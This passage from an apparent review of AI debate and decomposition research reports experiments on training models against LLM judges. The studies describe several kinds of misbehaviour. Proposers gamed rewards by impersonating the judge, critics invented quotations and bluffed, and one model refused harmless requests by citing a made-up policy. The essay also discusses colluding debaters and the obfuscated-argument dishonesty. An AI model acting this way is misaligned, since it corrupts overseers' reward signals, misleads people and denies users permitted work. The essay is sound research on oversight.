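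The condition explains existing results, which is easier than predicting new ones. Debate succeeded in three of the original five pairings, so an arbitrary ranking of the pairings would put those three on top one time in ten. The researchers also looked at more than one possible predictor, which makes a chance match more likely. Both halves of the condition failed in the same two pairings, so no case yet shows what happens when the critic is clearly better but the judge will not check, or the reverse. According to the paper, the test does not carry over neatly to debates with two assigned sides, the format used in most of the earlier literature.

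The part about the critic's advantage is better supported, because changing the judge changed the gain by about the expected amount. A developer with a few hundred marked programming problems could measure the critic and the judge separately and subtract to forecast reasonably well what a critique would add, before running any debates. Both measurements need an answer key, though. For a research plan or a security review, where nobody can mark a few hundred examples with confidence, the developer would have to assume that a critic who is better than the judge at contest problems is also better there.

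## What happens when models are trained to win debates

Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a training method because they thought developers could rarely repair a badly aligned model after training. Experiments with prompted models show only how a judge handles arguments from models that have never practised against that judge. Training gives both debaters thousands of chances to learn what the judge will believe. NYU's Alignment Research Group trained debaters partly to find out "whether the debate protocol can withstand optimization pressure".

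### Why the trained model's accuracy matters most

After training, developers would use only the model's opening answer, so the important measure is how often that answer is right. The judge's accuracy matters only because it affects what the model learns, and a judge that is wrong most of the time can still train the model well.

Suppose 90% of a model's answers are already correct. A judge who approves everything is right 90% of the time but teaches the model nothing. A harsh judge who approves 20% of the correct answers and 5% of the wrong ones is right only about 28% of the time. Yet a correct answer earns four times as much reward on average, and the model can learn from that difference. As Arcadia Alignment puts it, the judge's signal only has to be informative on average. But it stops being informative if the model finds a phrase that wins approval for right and wrong answers alike.

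In their 2026 training experiment, Kenton and colleagues tracked the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is less sensitive than accuracy to the share of correct answers:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP is the number of correct answers the judge approves, and TN is the number of wrong answers it rejects. FP is the number of wrong answers it approves, and FN is the number of correct answers it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores about 0. The harsh judge in the example scores about 0.12. Kenton and colleagues treat a falling MCC during training as the sign of reward hacking.

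### Early training with assigned sides

The first trained debaters argued for assigned answers, so the experiments could measure only the judge's accuracy. In 2023 Anthropic used reinforcement learning to train versions of Claude 2 to argue about stories hidden from the judge. The debaters became more convincing, and the accuracy of a judge trained alongside them rose from 73.1% to 77.7%. However, stronger debaters did not clearly improve any given judge's verdicts.

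A year later, *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* reported a small gain in judge accuracy. Training raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model's win rate against other versions of itself from 31% to 67%, and the accuracy of its GPT-4-Turbo judge rose by four percentage points. Training a lone consultant brought no such gain. The trained debaters quoted almost twice as much from the hidden story, which probably helped the judge more than their rebuttals did. Averaged over the stages of training, the judge was right 77% of the time after a debate and 75% after reading two opposing consultants who never saw each other's arguments.

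### A trained critic and a frozen judge

Kenton and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, let the model choose its own answers, which made it possible to measure whether those answers improved. Each debate went as follows:

1. The proposer, a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, read a competition mathematics problem, reasoned in private and wrote a solution.
2. The critic, which was the same model with different instructions, read the solution, reasoned in private and wrote a critique. Depending on the run, the limit was 50, 100 or 150 words.
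3. The judge, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, read both and decided whether the final answer was correct. It did this eight times independently.
4. The proposer's reward was the share of verdicts in its favour, and the critic received the rest. If six of the eight verdicts approved the solution, the proposer got 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

Training then updated the model in both roles and left the judge unchanged. The researchers used the true answers only to measure the results and to train one comparison model, which served as the ceiling. The model initially solved slightly fewer problems than the judge but soon overtook it.

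The baseline had no critic. The model's reward kept rising, while the judge's MCC fell steadily and the model's accuracy declined after an early peak. The model learned to write comments as if it were the judge or a critic, sound authoritative, and declare problems flawed. The impersonation appeared in about 90% of its solutions by the time training was 30% complete, and in nearly all by 60%. The judge's written verdicts shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

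Further runs on a fifth of the problems suggested why such tricks take hold. Training on fewer problems hurt performance on new ones much more when the model trained on true answers than when it trained against the judge. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a trick that fools the judge works on almost any problem, while mathematical skill is more specific. If so, rewarding cheating on a few problems could worsen a model's behaviour on many others.

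With a critic, the judge's MCC stayed stable for much longer than in the baseline, and accuracy peaked higher and stayed near that peak. Late in training, the proposer still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed, but it did not develop the other tricks seen in the baseline.

| Training method | Runs | Peak accuracy | Lower bound (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge without critic | 3 | 72.63% | 71.74% |
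| Debate | 4 | 74.74% | 73.69% |
| True answers | 1 | 77.30% | 75.85% |

With the model trained without a critic as the floor, these peaks give debate its PGR of 2.11 / 4.67, or about 0.45. This figure depends heavily on the estimated peaks. It would be 0.23 if debate's true peak were at its lower bound, and 0.66 if the ceiling were at its lower bound. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate has the higher peak at 99.87%, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because they counted several attempts at the same problem as independent.

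The researchers care more about the stability than about the two extra points. To stop the baseline at its peak, a developer must know when accuracy starts to fall, but without an answer key the developer sees only a reward that keeps rising. Debate training can run until it settles. Comparing peaks therefore makes the baseline look better than it would be in practice, because the researchers used the true answers to find each run's best point. A developer without those answers would probably train the baseline for too long and end up with a worse model.

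### What the critic learned

Early in training the critic often conceded that a solution was correct, but by the end it rarely did. Training produced the same behaviour whether the critic's instructions told it to confirm correct solutions or to make the strongest case against the solution. The critic learned to point out skipped steps and unjustified claims, which the judge found convincing. It also quibbled about the wording of problems, such as whether a number had to be real or could be complex. These quibbles sometimes won it a few of the eight verdicts but seldom a majority.

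The critic behaved worse with a weaker judge. Kenton and colleagues turned off the judge's private reasoning and limited its answers to fewer than fifty words, so that it could hardly solve the problems alone. The critic then easily swayed the judge by inventing quotations, falsely claiming that the proposer had misread the question, and writing in capital letters.

Letting the proposer reply improved the weak judge's verdicts. With the rebuttal, the trained model came close to the accuracy it reached with the standard judge and no rebuttal, even though the proposer's replies were also full of bold type and accusations. In preliminary runs with the standard judge, a rebuttal brought no advantage. Rebuttals had also made no difference to the judges in Elasky and colleagues' experiments with prompted models. They may matter more once a critic has learned to bluff, because the proposer can then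 expose false claims.

### Limits of the experiment

Debate training was slower than the baseline. The team cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the two players stable, and only about half of each batch trained the proposer. This could explain some of the delay in hacking, since each step changed the proposer less. It is unlikely to explain all of it, because the debate runs also reached a higher peak and the proposer avoided the most obvious tricks throughout.

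Accuracy levelled off about 40% of the way through training, well below the ceiling. Kenton and colleagues do not know why, but one of their tests suggests that the judge was part of the problem. They trained the critic alone, using true answers. It learned to identify correct solutions fairly well when rewarded for saying whether a solution was right, but improved slowly when rewarded for persuading the judge of the right verdict. The critic could therefore recognize many errors that it could not get the judge to accept. They suspect that the judge was either too inconsistent for the critic to learn from or too unlikely to change its initial verdict.

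Mathematics is also an unusual subject for debate because the judge had to decide only whether the final answer was correct, and a flawed argument can still reach the correct answer. Even after the critic exposes a flaw, the judge may therefore have to solve the problem to reach a verdict, which removes some of debate's theoretical advantage. In other ways, mathematics is easier to judge than most fuzzy tasks, because a disputed step usually has a definite answer. Kenton and colleagues expect an LLM judge to have more trouble telling sound reasoning from flattery or plausible talk when there is no definite answer.

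### Better answers from a worse judge

At about the same time, a smaller team ran a similar experiment with Qwen3-30B as proposer and critic and the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B as judge. They used the harder questions from MATH, a public set of competition problems. Every training method raised the proposer's accuracy. Debate did better than training without a critic and worse than training on true answers, as the team had hoped.

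The judge, however, became much less reliable. In a four-turn version, its verdicts deteriorated sharply after about 50 training steps, mostly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language. In the four-turn version, the critic first agreed with the solution, then attacked it in the last turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. A stronger judge, the same Qwen model as the debaters, deteriorated in the same way but more slowly.

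The proposer could keep improving because training compared each of its solutions with other attempts at the same problem. If the judge rejects almost everything but rejects correct solutions slightly less often, like the harsh judge in the earlier example, correct solutions still score higher on average. That difference is small, and the training signal would disappear if the critic became equally persuasive against correct and incorrect solutions.

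The results come from a single run of each method, and the team had put more effort into its debate instructions than into the baseline's. Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference from their own experiment to the choice of problems. The Qwen model could already solve most of them, and they think this is why the other team limited its reasoning to 768 tokens. When most solutions are correct, a critic rewarded for attacking will mostly attack correct work. The other team's critiques could also be several times as long as Kenton's. Either difference could explain why only one of the judges remained reliable, and no experiment has separated their effects.

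### Whether the critic has to train

An adversary that improves along with the proposer is central to the original proposal. Arcadia Alignment tested whether such an adversary is necessary, using repeated selection as a substitute for training that takes less compute. For each of 28 questions in programming, visual puzzles and formal proofs, a model such as Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution. A weaker judge, usually Qwen3.6-35B, then estimated how likely each solution was to be correct, given each critique.

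To optimize the proposer, the researchers imagined drawing n of the N solutions at random, with repeats allowed, and keeping the one with the highest score. If r is a solution's rank, with N the best, the probability of keeping it is

P = (r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ

With 50 solutions and n = 10, the judge's favourite is chosen 18% of the time, compared with 2% at random. The critic was optimized in the same way, by keeping the most damaging critique of the solution.

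Selecting solutions by the judge's score alone raised accuracy by about 20 points on the puzzles but lowered it on the programming questions. Adding a critic prevented that decline. Optimizing the critic made almost no further difference in any of the three subjects. On programming and puzzles, the critic helped more than giving the proposer an equivalent amount of extra thinking, but on proofs the extra thinking was better. A rebuttal helped on programming and puzzles but hurt on proofs.

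A follow-up analysis suggested that additional critiques help mainly by letting the judge's scores be averaged. Averaging over many ordinary critiques considerably improved the choice of solution, while searching for the most damaging critique added little, except on programming questions with a rebuttal. Better critics did help on some questions. In five of the ten programming problems, the stronger critiques were more likely to contain an input on which the program failed. On another problem, even the best critic could not find such an input, and optimizing the critic made the selected solutions worse.

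After training models, Kenton and colleagues concluded instead that the proposer and critic have to train together. In preliminary runs, keeping the critic fixed while the proposer trained worked no better than having no critic, and sometimes worked worse.

These findings may be compatible. A proposer that trains for long enough can learn what a fixed critic tends to miss and exploit it on every later question. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges that selecting the best of ten solutions to one question does not allow such learning. Its critics also had no private reasoning, so they often listed several imaginary flaws before finding a real one, which would make a judge suspicious. There were also too few questions to detect small benefits. The null result is therefore good evidence that a prompted critic is enough under mild pressure, but only weak evidence about long training runs.

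### What an adversary adds in a simpler game

A 2026 follow-up to Irving and colleagues' image game varied more precisely how hard the players optimized, from random choice to perfect play. Players who could see the whole picture chose which 4 of its 36 squares to show the judge, a small image classifier. The six sets of pictures included handwritten digits, clothing and everyday objects. The main measure was how often the lead player committed to the correct label, which corresponds to the accuracy of a trained proposer.

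The judge had learned from randomly chosen squares and then stayed fixed. As a lone consultant optimized harder, its chosen labels became less accurate on all six sets, by 3 to 23 percentage points. When an adversary chose half of the squares, accuracy stayed roughly level. So far, this pattern matches what Kenton and colleagues found with language models.

The follow-up also included a comparison that the language experiments lacked, which averaged the fixed judge's opinion over every possible set of four squares, without any strategic choice. This did nearly as well as debate, which never beat it by more than three points. The researchers then trained the judge on the evidence that each game produced, so that it learned how players try to mislead, and the consultant became as good as the debaters. On handwritten digits, the judge that could see the consultant's claim was right 94.4% of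 the time, and none of the debate versions exceeded 94.1%.

The researchers conclude that the adversary mainly kept the other player away from the rare combinations of squares that fooled the judge. It did not help the judge settle questions normally beyond its ability, which is the benefit Irving and colleagues predict in theory. Kenton's results seem consistent with this, since debate prevented a collapse but raised the peak by only two points. However, the image players could show evidence but not explain it, and random squares were already quite informative. A judge would learn much less from a few random lines of a long proof, so an adversary may contribute more when the players can reason in words.

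### A better judge without a critic

Developers might try to avoid hacking by improving the judge. Kenton and colleagues tried two simple aids. When they showed the judge two solutions to compare, the model hacked the judge faster. They also made the model write its solutions in short numbered steps, but accuracy peaked lower and then fell quickly.

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a judge that reasons before giving a score is harder to fool. They had a strong model, gpt-oss-120b, rate answers to open-ended requests, and trained smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce its ratings. They then trained other models to get high scores from these small judges and used the strong model to check the results.

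Judges that gave a score immediately failed at every size from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, although the larger ones took longer to hack. Judges that had learned to reason from the strong model's reasoning appeared to do much better, because the strong model also gave high scores to the models trained with these judges.

When the researchers read the answers, they found that a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters had learned to refuse requests. It cited an invented policy that forbade the task, then added a note praising its own refusal. Asked for 350 words on habits that lead to success, it claimed that the platform did not allow essays. The trick still worked after the researchers rewrote the strong judge's instructions to warn against it. The model scored 89.6% on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark, with GPT-4.1 as judge, while Gemini 2.5 scored 85.2%.

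In a post about their experiment, Kenton and colleagues suggest that future debate research on fuzzy tasks could use a more powerful judge, kept out of training, in place of an answer key. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, a judge in this role approved worthless answers. Part of the problem was probably that the small judges used in training had learned from the same strong model that later checked the results. When the small judges learned without the strong model's reasoning, the models they trained could not fool it. But the trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which had no role in the training. A critic might have exposed the trick by pointing out that the request was harmless. Liu and colleagues did not train with a critic, so it is still unknown whether one would have learned to do this.

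### Word limits as engineering or as a warning

Debate needed a word limit. Without one, Kenton's long-winded critic won almost every time and the proposer's accuracy collapsed. How much this counts against debate depends on whether a word limit is an ordinary rule or whether needing one is a sign that debate does not favour the truth.

There are good reasons to regard the word limit as ordinary engineering. Irving and colleagues' original game already consisted of short statements "up to a limit". Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words gave similar results, so the method does not depend on an exact length. The critic could also still reason privately for as long as it needed. Developers could detect this failure without an answer key, because the proposer earns almost no reward when the critic wins almost every debate.

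The pessimistic interpretation is that the extra text swayed the judge whether or not the criticism was sound. If the game favours the truth, a critic with more space should gain most against wrong solutions, because those contain real flaws to explain. Kenton's critic instead won against nearly all solutions. However, Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the length limit can prevent the critic from explaining a subtle error that the judge needs to understand.

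The roles may be part of the problem. The proposer must commit to an answer before it knows what the criticism will be, while the critic sees the solution first and never has to defend an answer of its own. In Irving and colleagues' 2018 image game, with six pixels to reveal, an honest player who moved first won 87.4% of the time against a liar who had to name a false digit in advance, but only 67.4% when the liar did not have to commit to a digit. The honest proposer in Kenton's game is in a similar position to the honest player in the second case, because its opponent does not have to commit to an answer either.

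Researchers have suggested changes that would address this more directly than a word limit. The team that trained Qwen debaters proposes penalizing critics when the proposer exposes a false objection, or having both sides give their final statements at the same time. The image follow-up proposes requiring the critic to name a rival answer at the end. These rules would discourage empty criticism without shortening honest explanations, but nobody has yet shown that they work in training.

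The evidence doesn't fully fit either interpretation. With the standard judge, true answers had an advantage in short exchanges but lost it in long ones. A weaker judge was more vulnerable to bluffing even with the word limit, though allowing a rebuttal recovered much of the loss. How well the game favours truth therefore seems to depend on the judge as well as the rules. If word limits are ordinary engineering, better judges should be able to handle longer critiques. If they are a warning, developers will have to shorten critiques as debaters become more capable than their judges, until a critic no longer has room to explain a real flaw. Researchers could test this by measuring how long critiques can get before training becomes unstable, using several combinations of judge and debater.

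### Does it matter if the critic lies?

DeepMind's answer to some of these worries is that developers would deploy only the proposer's first response. Kenton and colleagues compare the critic to "a highly motivated defense attorney" who argues as strongly as possible whether or not the client is guilty. They would still consider the debate to be working correctly if the critic lied, as long as the proposer's answers became more accurate and better aligned. They also see some benefit in the critic's advantage, because the proposer then has to write an exceptionally convincing solution.

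The Qwen experiment supports this reply, since its proposer improved while the critic misled the judge. The reply is weaker where the critic's lies affect the reward for correct and incorrect solutions equally, because the proposer then has nothing to learn from. This seems to have happened when Kenton's critic had no word limit, and the team admits that the critic's behaviour "does not necessarily inspire confidence".

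The reply also assumes that the critic tries to win. If both players were already misaligned, they could cooperate to fool the judge. Kenton and colleagues accept this and propose starting debate training before models are misaligned enough to collude, so that competition keeps them from learning to. They therefore consider debate more useful for shaping a model during training than for restraining one that developers already distrust.

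In their experiment, the proposer and the critic were the same model, so the model a developer would deploy had also learned to nitpick and, with a weak judge, to invent quotations. Using separate models would avoid this but double the memory required. Kenton and colleagues leave the effect of debate training on deception and similar behaviour to future work. However, one of their main reasons for wanting accurate rewards is that bad behaviour rewarded in one setting may spread to others, and a critic that wins by bluffing is being rewarded for bad behaviour.

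## Breaking hard questions into parts that people can check

Decomposition gives each person only part of the problem, whereas in the debates described so far, a single judge reads the whole dispute. Suppose a company must decide whether a 400-page report shows that a model is safe, and nobody has time to read all of it. One person checks whether the conclusion follows from five findings. Five others each check one finding against a chapter summary, and more people check the summaries against the pages. The hypothesis is that such a group can answer questions, or check answers, that none of its members could handle alone.

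In 2018 an engineer at Ought built a program that records how a person breaks down a question and reuses the pattern. After someone had worked through two short expressions in the lambda calculus, a minimal programming language, the program could evaluate every other expression by itself. The lambda calculus can express any computation, so small steps can in principle reach any computable answer. It is still uncertain whether people can find the steps for a question about policy or safety, and whether there would be few enough steps to manage.

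### Question trees and relays

Ought tested this with people, because language models then could not reason well enough. In late 2018 it ran seven one-hour sessions, each with seven to ten participants from OpenAI and similar organisations. In most sessions, the participants answered reading comprehension questions from the SAT, an American college entrance exam. Each participant saw one question or subquestion at a time, usually for 90 seconds, and could answer it or split it further.

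The groups solved only a few of the questions. A question that takes one person five to ten minutes took a group at least one or two hours, which was longer than a session. Ought thought that participants would learn to solve such questions reliably with more practice and time, and called decomposition "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard". It also doubted that these questions had tested the difficult part of the problem.

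A second set of experiments dropped the tree of questions. Each participant spent ten minutes on a mathematical programming puzzle before passing notes and code to the next person. Participants made 281 attempts on 40 puzzles and solved four.

That failure is less clear than it looks, because the average puzzle received only about seven attempts, or 70 minutes of work. Some participants could not have solved the puzzles even alone, and some inherited bugs from strangers. Before anyone played, one researcher who was hopeful about decomposition estimated that one of the harder puzzles, about five hours' work for one person, would take more than 250 person-hours in relay. All 40 puzzles together received 47 person-hours. Ought described both sets of experiments as exploratory and said that they were not meant to provide substantial evidence for or against the hypothesis.

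### From producing answers to checking them

In March 2019 Ought stopped asking participants to produce answers and asked them to compare answers that experts had already written. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) gives several reasons for the change. Checking an answer is often easier than producing one, as with a Sudoku. If a model can already produce good answers, nobody needs to rebuild that ability out of small steps. A procedure for comparing answers also provides a reward for training. Ought had also been discouraged to find that producing an answer to any interesting task required "extremely large trees of work".

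In the new experiments, a judge had to decide what a critic thought of a music album, but could read at most 650 characters. Two experts had read the whole review. One gave an honest answer and the other a plausible false one, and neither could misquote the text. The judge could ask up to six questions. Each question started another round, in which a different judge chose between the experts' answers to it. The rounds continued until a judge could decide without asking anything.

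The trees remained large. In one, 22 people worked on 195 assignments over more than two months without producing a final answer. Ought had hoped that good ways of questioning the experts would emerge as people played, but most of the tactics suited only this game. Ought reported that it had not yet shown that the method worked reliably.

Ought got the trees of sub-questions to finish by having the two experts agree on one branch to explore and concede the rest. This saves a lot of work, but it requires the honest expert to know which branch contains the error. That requirement later became the main theoretical objection to recursive debate.

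### Forty-nine arguments about film reviews

Ought (January 2020) published a simpler experiment. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then supported the claim with subclaims, and each subclaim with quotations. Another expert added quotations that undermined the argument. Each judge saw one step and estimated how likely the claim was to be true given the evidence for it. The group accepted an argument only if it accepted every step.

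This rule makes long arguments fragile. If judges accept each sound step with probability s and their errors are independent, a sound argument with n steps passes with probability

P = sⁿ

If each step independently has a 90% chance of passing, an argument of four steps passes 66% of the time and one of twenty steps passes 12% of the time. The research lab Ought therefore had at least four people judge every step and combined their estimates.

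Judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance. With subclaims and quotations, judges in the best setting reached the right verdict on 34 of 49 arguments, or 69%. They rejected 24 of the 25 false claims but accepted only 10 of the 24 true ones. Rejecting every claim would have scored 51%, and the judges beat that by accepting ten true claims and only one false one.

The 69% accuracy is also optimistic, because Ought chose the settings after seeing the results. It used nearly the most sceptical estimate for each step and accepted the step if that estimate was at least 23%. With the median estimate and a 75% threshold, accuracy fell to 55%. Judges disagreed widely about individual steps, even though each argument had only one to five steps, and they tended to believe claims whether or not they were true.

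Arguments with subclaims did not do significantly better than arguments that supported the main claim directly with quotations. The experiment therefore shows that evidence helped the judges, but not whether dividing the argument into more steps helped them further.

The errors are more informative than the averages. Under a less sceptical setting, the judges accepted nine false claims, and in eight of them they did not notice that a key piece of evidence was missing. For example, one expert claimed that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread worldwide despite a ban in China. The subclaims said that the film was political and that the reviewer was glad it was spreading, but the reviewer was actually pleased about the film's artistic treatment of history. The rebutting expert could not point out the missing evidence because rebuttals could contain only quotations.

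Some true claims had the opposite problem. A review might take two paragraphs to describe scenes that make a film avant-garde without using the word, and no short quotation conveys their combined effect. This resembles Barnes's example of the story that hints that a character is lying. Ought thought that larger arguments and written rebuttals would help in such cases, but had not tried them.

### Why the experiments ended

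The film review study is the last report on human experiments in *Updates*, Ought's list of its publications. By October 2020 Ought was building Elicit, a tool that helps people make and record forecasts. According to Ought's *Judgmental forecasting today* (2020), it chose this work because good reasoning would have to become cheap and abundant, and "human work is too expensive" for that. Ought still expected that training AI to surpass people at such reasoning would probably require "yet unproven approaches such as factored cognition, factored evaluation, or debate", and it saw forecasting as a place to develop them.

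Elicit later became a research assistant that finds and summarizes academic papers. A co-founder of Ought described this as a continuation of the human experiments, now that language models could do the small steps. Ought also published a software library and a tutorial for decomposition with language models. In September 2023, Ought (2023) announced that Elicit had become a separate company and taken most of the staff, and that Ought would have minimal operations for the next few years.

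Researchers may abandon a line of research because the hypothesis failed a fair test, because the tests were inconclusive, or because they found something they preferred to do. Refuting the hypothesis would have required practised participants with enough time, and some evidence that they failed because the question could not be divided. None of Ought's experiments came close to meeting these conditions. The record suggests that the tests were inconclusive and that Ought then changed its priorities.

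The results still count slightly against decomposition. Ought had expected people to discover good strategies through play, and they mostly did not. It also found twice that the work grew much faster than it had hoped. Ought would have had more reason to continue if the judges had handled the film reviews easily. But it had chosen tasks where success would be impressive and failure hard to interpret, so the end of the programme doesn't count as a negative result.

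### The evidence from ordinary organisations

John Wentworth argued in 2022 that these experiments were unnecessary because companies and governments already test decomposition every day. He called the ideal form of decomposition an infinite bureaucracy, an endless hierarchy in which each person has little time but can delegate to others, who can delegate in turn. He argued that real bureaucracies work badly even though most people in them are honestly trying to help, because it is hard to coordinate people and define what they pass to one another.

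A business owner, for example, knows what the company needs, and a lawyer knows contract law, but Wentworth expects the two of them to write a worse contract than an owner who is also an expert in law. He made the same point about a product designer and a programmer, from his own experience. He also reported that a participant in Ought's relays had said the notes were mostly useless and that eventually one person would ignore them and solve the puzzle alone.

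Wentworth accepts that some problems divide well, such as manufacturing on an assembly line. But he argues that aligning AI by decomposition would require dividing every subproblem of alignment, so a single indivisible subproblem would defeat the approach.

Several researchers replied that groups of people are a poor stand-in for copies of a model. Employees have different interests, which economists use to explain many of firms' inefficiencies, but copies of one model might share a goal. Developers could also design one elaborate method of collaboration and give it to every copy, whereas a company has to train each employee. The copies could also far outnumber any company's staff. If each copy can ask two subquestions and training repeats the process a hundred times, the result approximates a hierarchy of 2¹⁰⁰ workers.

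Wentworth accepted the point about designing the procedure once, and said that it deserved more attention and a test with people. He rejected the others, arguing that start-ups of about twenty people with a shared goal still had plenty of coordination problems, and that larger organisations usually have more. He added that a huge hierarchy could select for persuasive messages. If a worker near the bottom writes that the person at the top urgently needs to know something, others may pass the message up because it is compelling, whether or not it is true.

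Ought's chief operating officer, writing as jungofthewon, thought people could play "an endless and uninteresting game" of finding real-world examples for and against decomposition. She preferred to discuss how researchers could update their views based on results, for example by recording their predictions before an experiment. Wentworth answered that existing organisations provide far more evidence than any experiment, at far lower cost.

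Wentworth's examples set a higher standard than the original proposal requires. He compares a lawyer and an owner working together with one person who has both kinds of knowledge, whereas Christiano and colleagues need the team only to do better than a single copy of the model. An owner with a lawyer surely writes a better contract than an owner alone. The higher standard still matters later, because developers will not use decomposition if ordinary training produces much more capable models.

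The argument is also a stronger objection to dividing the work than to dividing the checking. An auditor can find a false entry in a company's accounts without being able to run the company. But Ought's judges had trouble with checking too, often because the meaning of one part depended on something in another, a problem similar to the one Wentworth describes.

### Tasks that divide easily

Language models have done better on questions that divide into parts in obvious ways. EleutherAI compared asking GPT-3 directly for the value of a nested arithmetic expression with having it write out each step. Even the simplest expressions required operations in sequence, and more deeply nested ones required more of them.

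| Depth of the expression | Direct answer | Step by step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.4% | 66.4% |
| 2 | 4.4% | 39.5% |
| 3 | 1.6% | 17.2% |

The relative benefit grew with depth, from about four times the direct score to about eleven times, but accuracy fell quickly. If each level had been as reliable as the first, accuracy at depth 3 would have been about 29%. EleutherAI inferred that the individual steps had also become too complex for the model. On mathematical word problems, where part of the difficulty is deciding what to calculate, GPT-3 stayed close to the 20% expected from guessing, even with worked solutions as examples. Current models are much better at both tasks, but it still matters that the rules of arithmetic supply the decomposition, whereas the solver of a word problem has to find it.

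The best-known success was in summarizing books. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained versions of GPT-3 to summarize short sections of a novel, then groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary covered the book. People could judge each small summary against the text it came from without having read the novel, so they could supervise a task that would otherwise take them many hours per example.

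The trained model produced sensible summaries of entire books and matched the quality of human summaries for about 5% of them. The study is stronger evidence for decomposition than Ought's experiments, because the human feedback trained a model that did the complete task. The low match rate also reflects information lost between the parts. A detail in the second chapter may seem trivial until the thirtieth, and by then the summary of the second chapter has left it out.

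A book also has a natural order, and every section gets the same instructions, so nobody had to work out how to divide each one. The model that wrote the summaries had no incentive to hide anything. An overseer who suspects a model of misleading people needs decomposition to work even when that model chooses the parts.

### A long argument with one hidden flaw

*Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes how breaking a question into parts can fail. A dishonest debater can divide a false claim into many subclaims, nearly all of them true, so that nobody, including the dishonest debater, can find the false one.

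For example, suppose Alice claims that a 1,000-digit number x is prime, when it is actually the product of two large primes. A number that is not prime has a prime factor no larger than its square root, so Alice splits the candidate divisors from 2 up to the square root of x into 1,000 ranges and claims that each range contains no divisors of x. The subclaim about the range containing the smaller prime factor is false, and the other 999 are true.

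Bob knows that Alice is wrong, because fast tests can show that a number is not prime without finding a divisor. But the rules require him to choose one range to dispute, and finding the right one would mean factoring x, for which no practical method is known. If he guesses, he has one chance in a thousand. Even if he guesses right, Alice can split that range into another thousand and he has to guess again.

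Irving and colleagues' example of counting primes has the same structure, but they assumed perfect players, who could always find the false count. Obfuscation works against real players because they can't always find the error.

The judge could run the fast test for this claim, but most important questions have no such test. Bob may have good reasons to think the conclusion is false without being able to identify the mistake. If the judge lets him win by saying that there must be a mistake somewhere, he can defeat any sound argument the same way. If the judge insists that he identify the mistake, Alice can win with an argument that both players know is false. Changing the time limits or recruiting better debaters would not remove this dilemma, so it is one of the few objections that could apply to every form of recursive debate. Ought's single-branch rule has the same weakness.

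It is unclear how often the problem would arise in practice. Alice needs a false argument whose flaw even a capable opponent can't find, and prime numbers are unusually well suited to such arguments. But training a model to win would strongly reward it for finding others, just as trained critics learned to exploit their judges' weaknesses.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras propose a fix in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). Alice, now the prover, still divides the claim into subclaims. Bob, now the estimator, gives the probability that each subclaim is true instead of having to find the false one. Alice then chooses which subclaim to examine further, and she gains by choosing one where Bob's estimate is wrong.

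In the prime number example, Bob cannot tell the 1,000 ranges apart, so he gives each subclaim a probability of 99.9%. These estimates are consistent with his belief that Alice is wrong, since they imply that about one of the thousand subclaims is false. To show that one of his estimates is badly wrong, Alice would have to pick the false subclaim, which she cannot find. His estimate for any other subclaim is off by only a thousandth. If she obfuscates again in the next round, the possible error shrinks to at most 1/q² for q subclaims, which here is one in a million. Alice therefore no longer gains by hiding the flaw where neither player can see it.

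The repair makes things harder for an honest Alice. Suppose x is prime and all 1,000 subclaims are true. A stubborn Bob can still assign each subclaim a probability of 99.9% and maintain that the conclusion is doubtful, because if the subclaims were independent, the probability that all of them were true would be 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. Whichever subclaim Alice chooses, she can show only that his probability for it was 0.1 percentage points too low.

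The theory therefore assumes a stable argument, one in which small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims do not greatly change the verdict on the main claim. An argument based on 1,000 measurements is stable if it only needs most of them to be right, but a proof in which every line must hold is unstable, at least in its usual form. The guarantee for the honest side applies only where a stable argument exists.

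This is a substantial restriction for AI safety. The claim that a program contains no backdoor is false if even one file contains one. Someone might find a stable argument for such a claim, for example by checking each file in several independent ways until the remaining doubt is negligible. But the theory doesn't guarantee that one exists for the questions overseers most need to answer. Prover-estimator debate narrows a general objection to the question of which true claims have stable arguments. This is progress, because researchers can study that question one subject at a time.

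### An attempt to train the two players

The theory also assumes that the estimator responds to the prover about as well as possible. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) tested whether ordinary training produces such players, using QuALITY, the reading test from the early debate experiments. The prover defended an answer to a question about a passage by dividing it into subclaims, the estimator assigned each a probability, and the prover chose which one to pursue. At the end of the chain, a much stronger model such as gpt-5-mini checked the last claim.

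Both players began as copies of a Llama model with one billion parameters. In each training round, the estimator learned to reduce its Brier score, the average of (y − p)², where p is its estimate and y is 1 for a true subclaim and 0 for a false one. Reinforcement learning updated the prover every fifth round.

Neither player improved much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and its Brier score fluctuated without a clear trend. The prover's average reward was mostly negative. Larger versions, with three and eight billion parameters, also did not learn steadily. In a sample debate, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support. The estimator answered close to 50% each time, even though it could read the passage.

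In their abstract, Guan and Hou write that the players "converge to degenerate strategies" that exploit the estimator or convey no information. But their measurements suggest that the prover had not discovered an exploit, because its output hardly moved away from that of the original model. They acknowledge that a prover with no training would probably have behaved much the same. The main runs lasted at most 100 rounds, with an update every fifth round, so the prover received only about 20 updates, each with a penalty for departing from its starting point.

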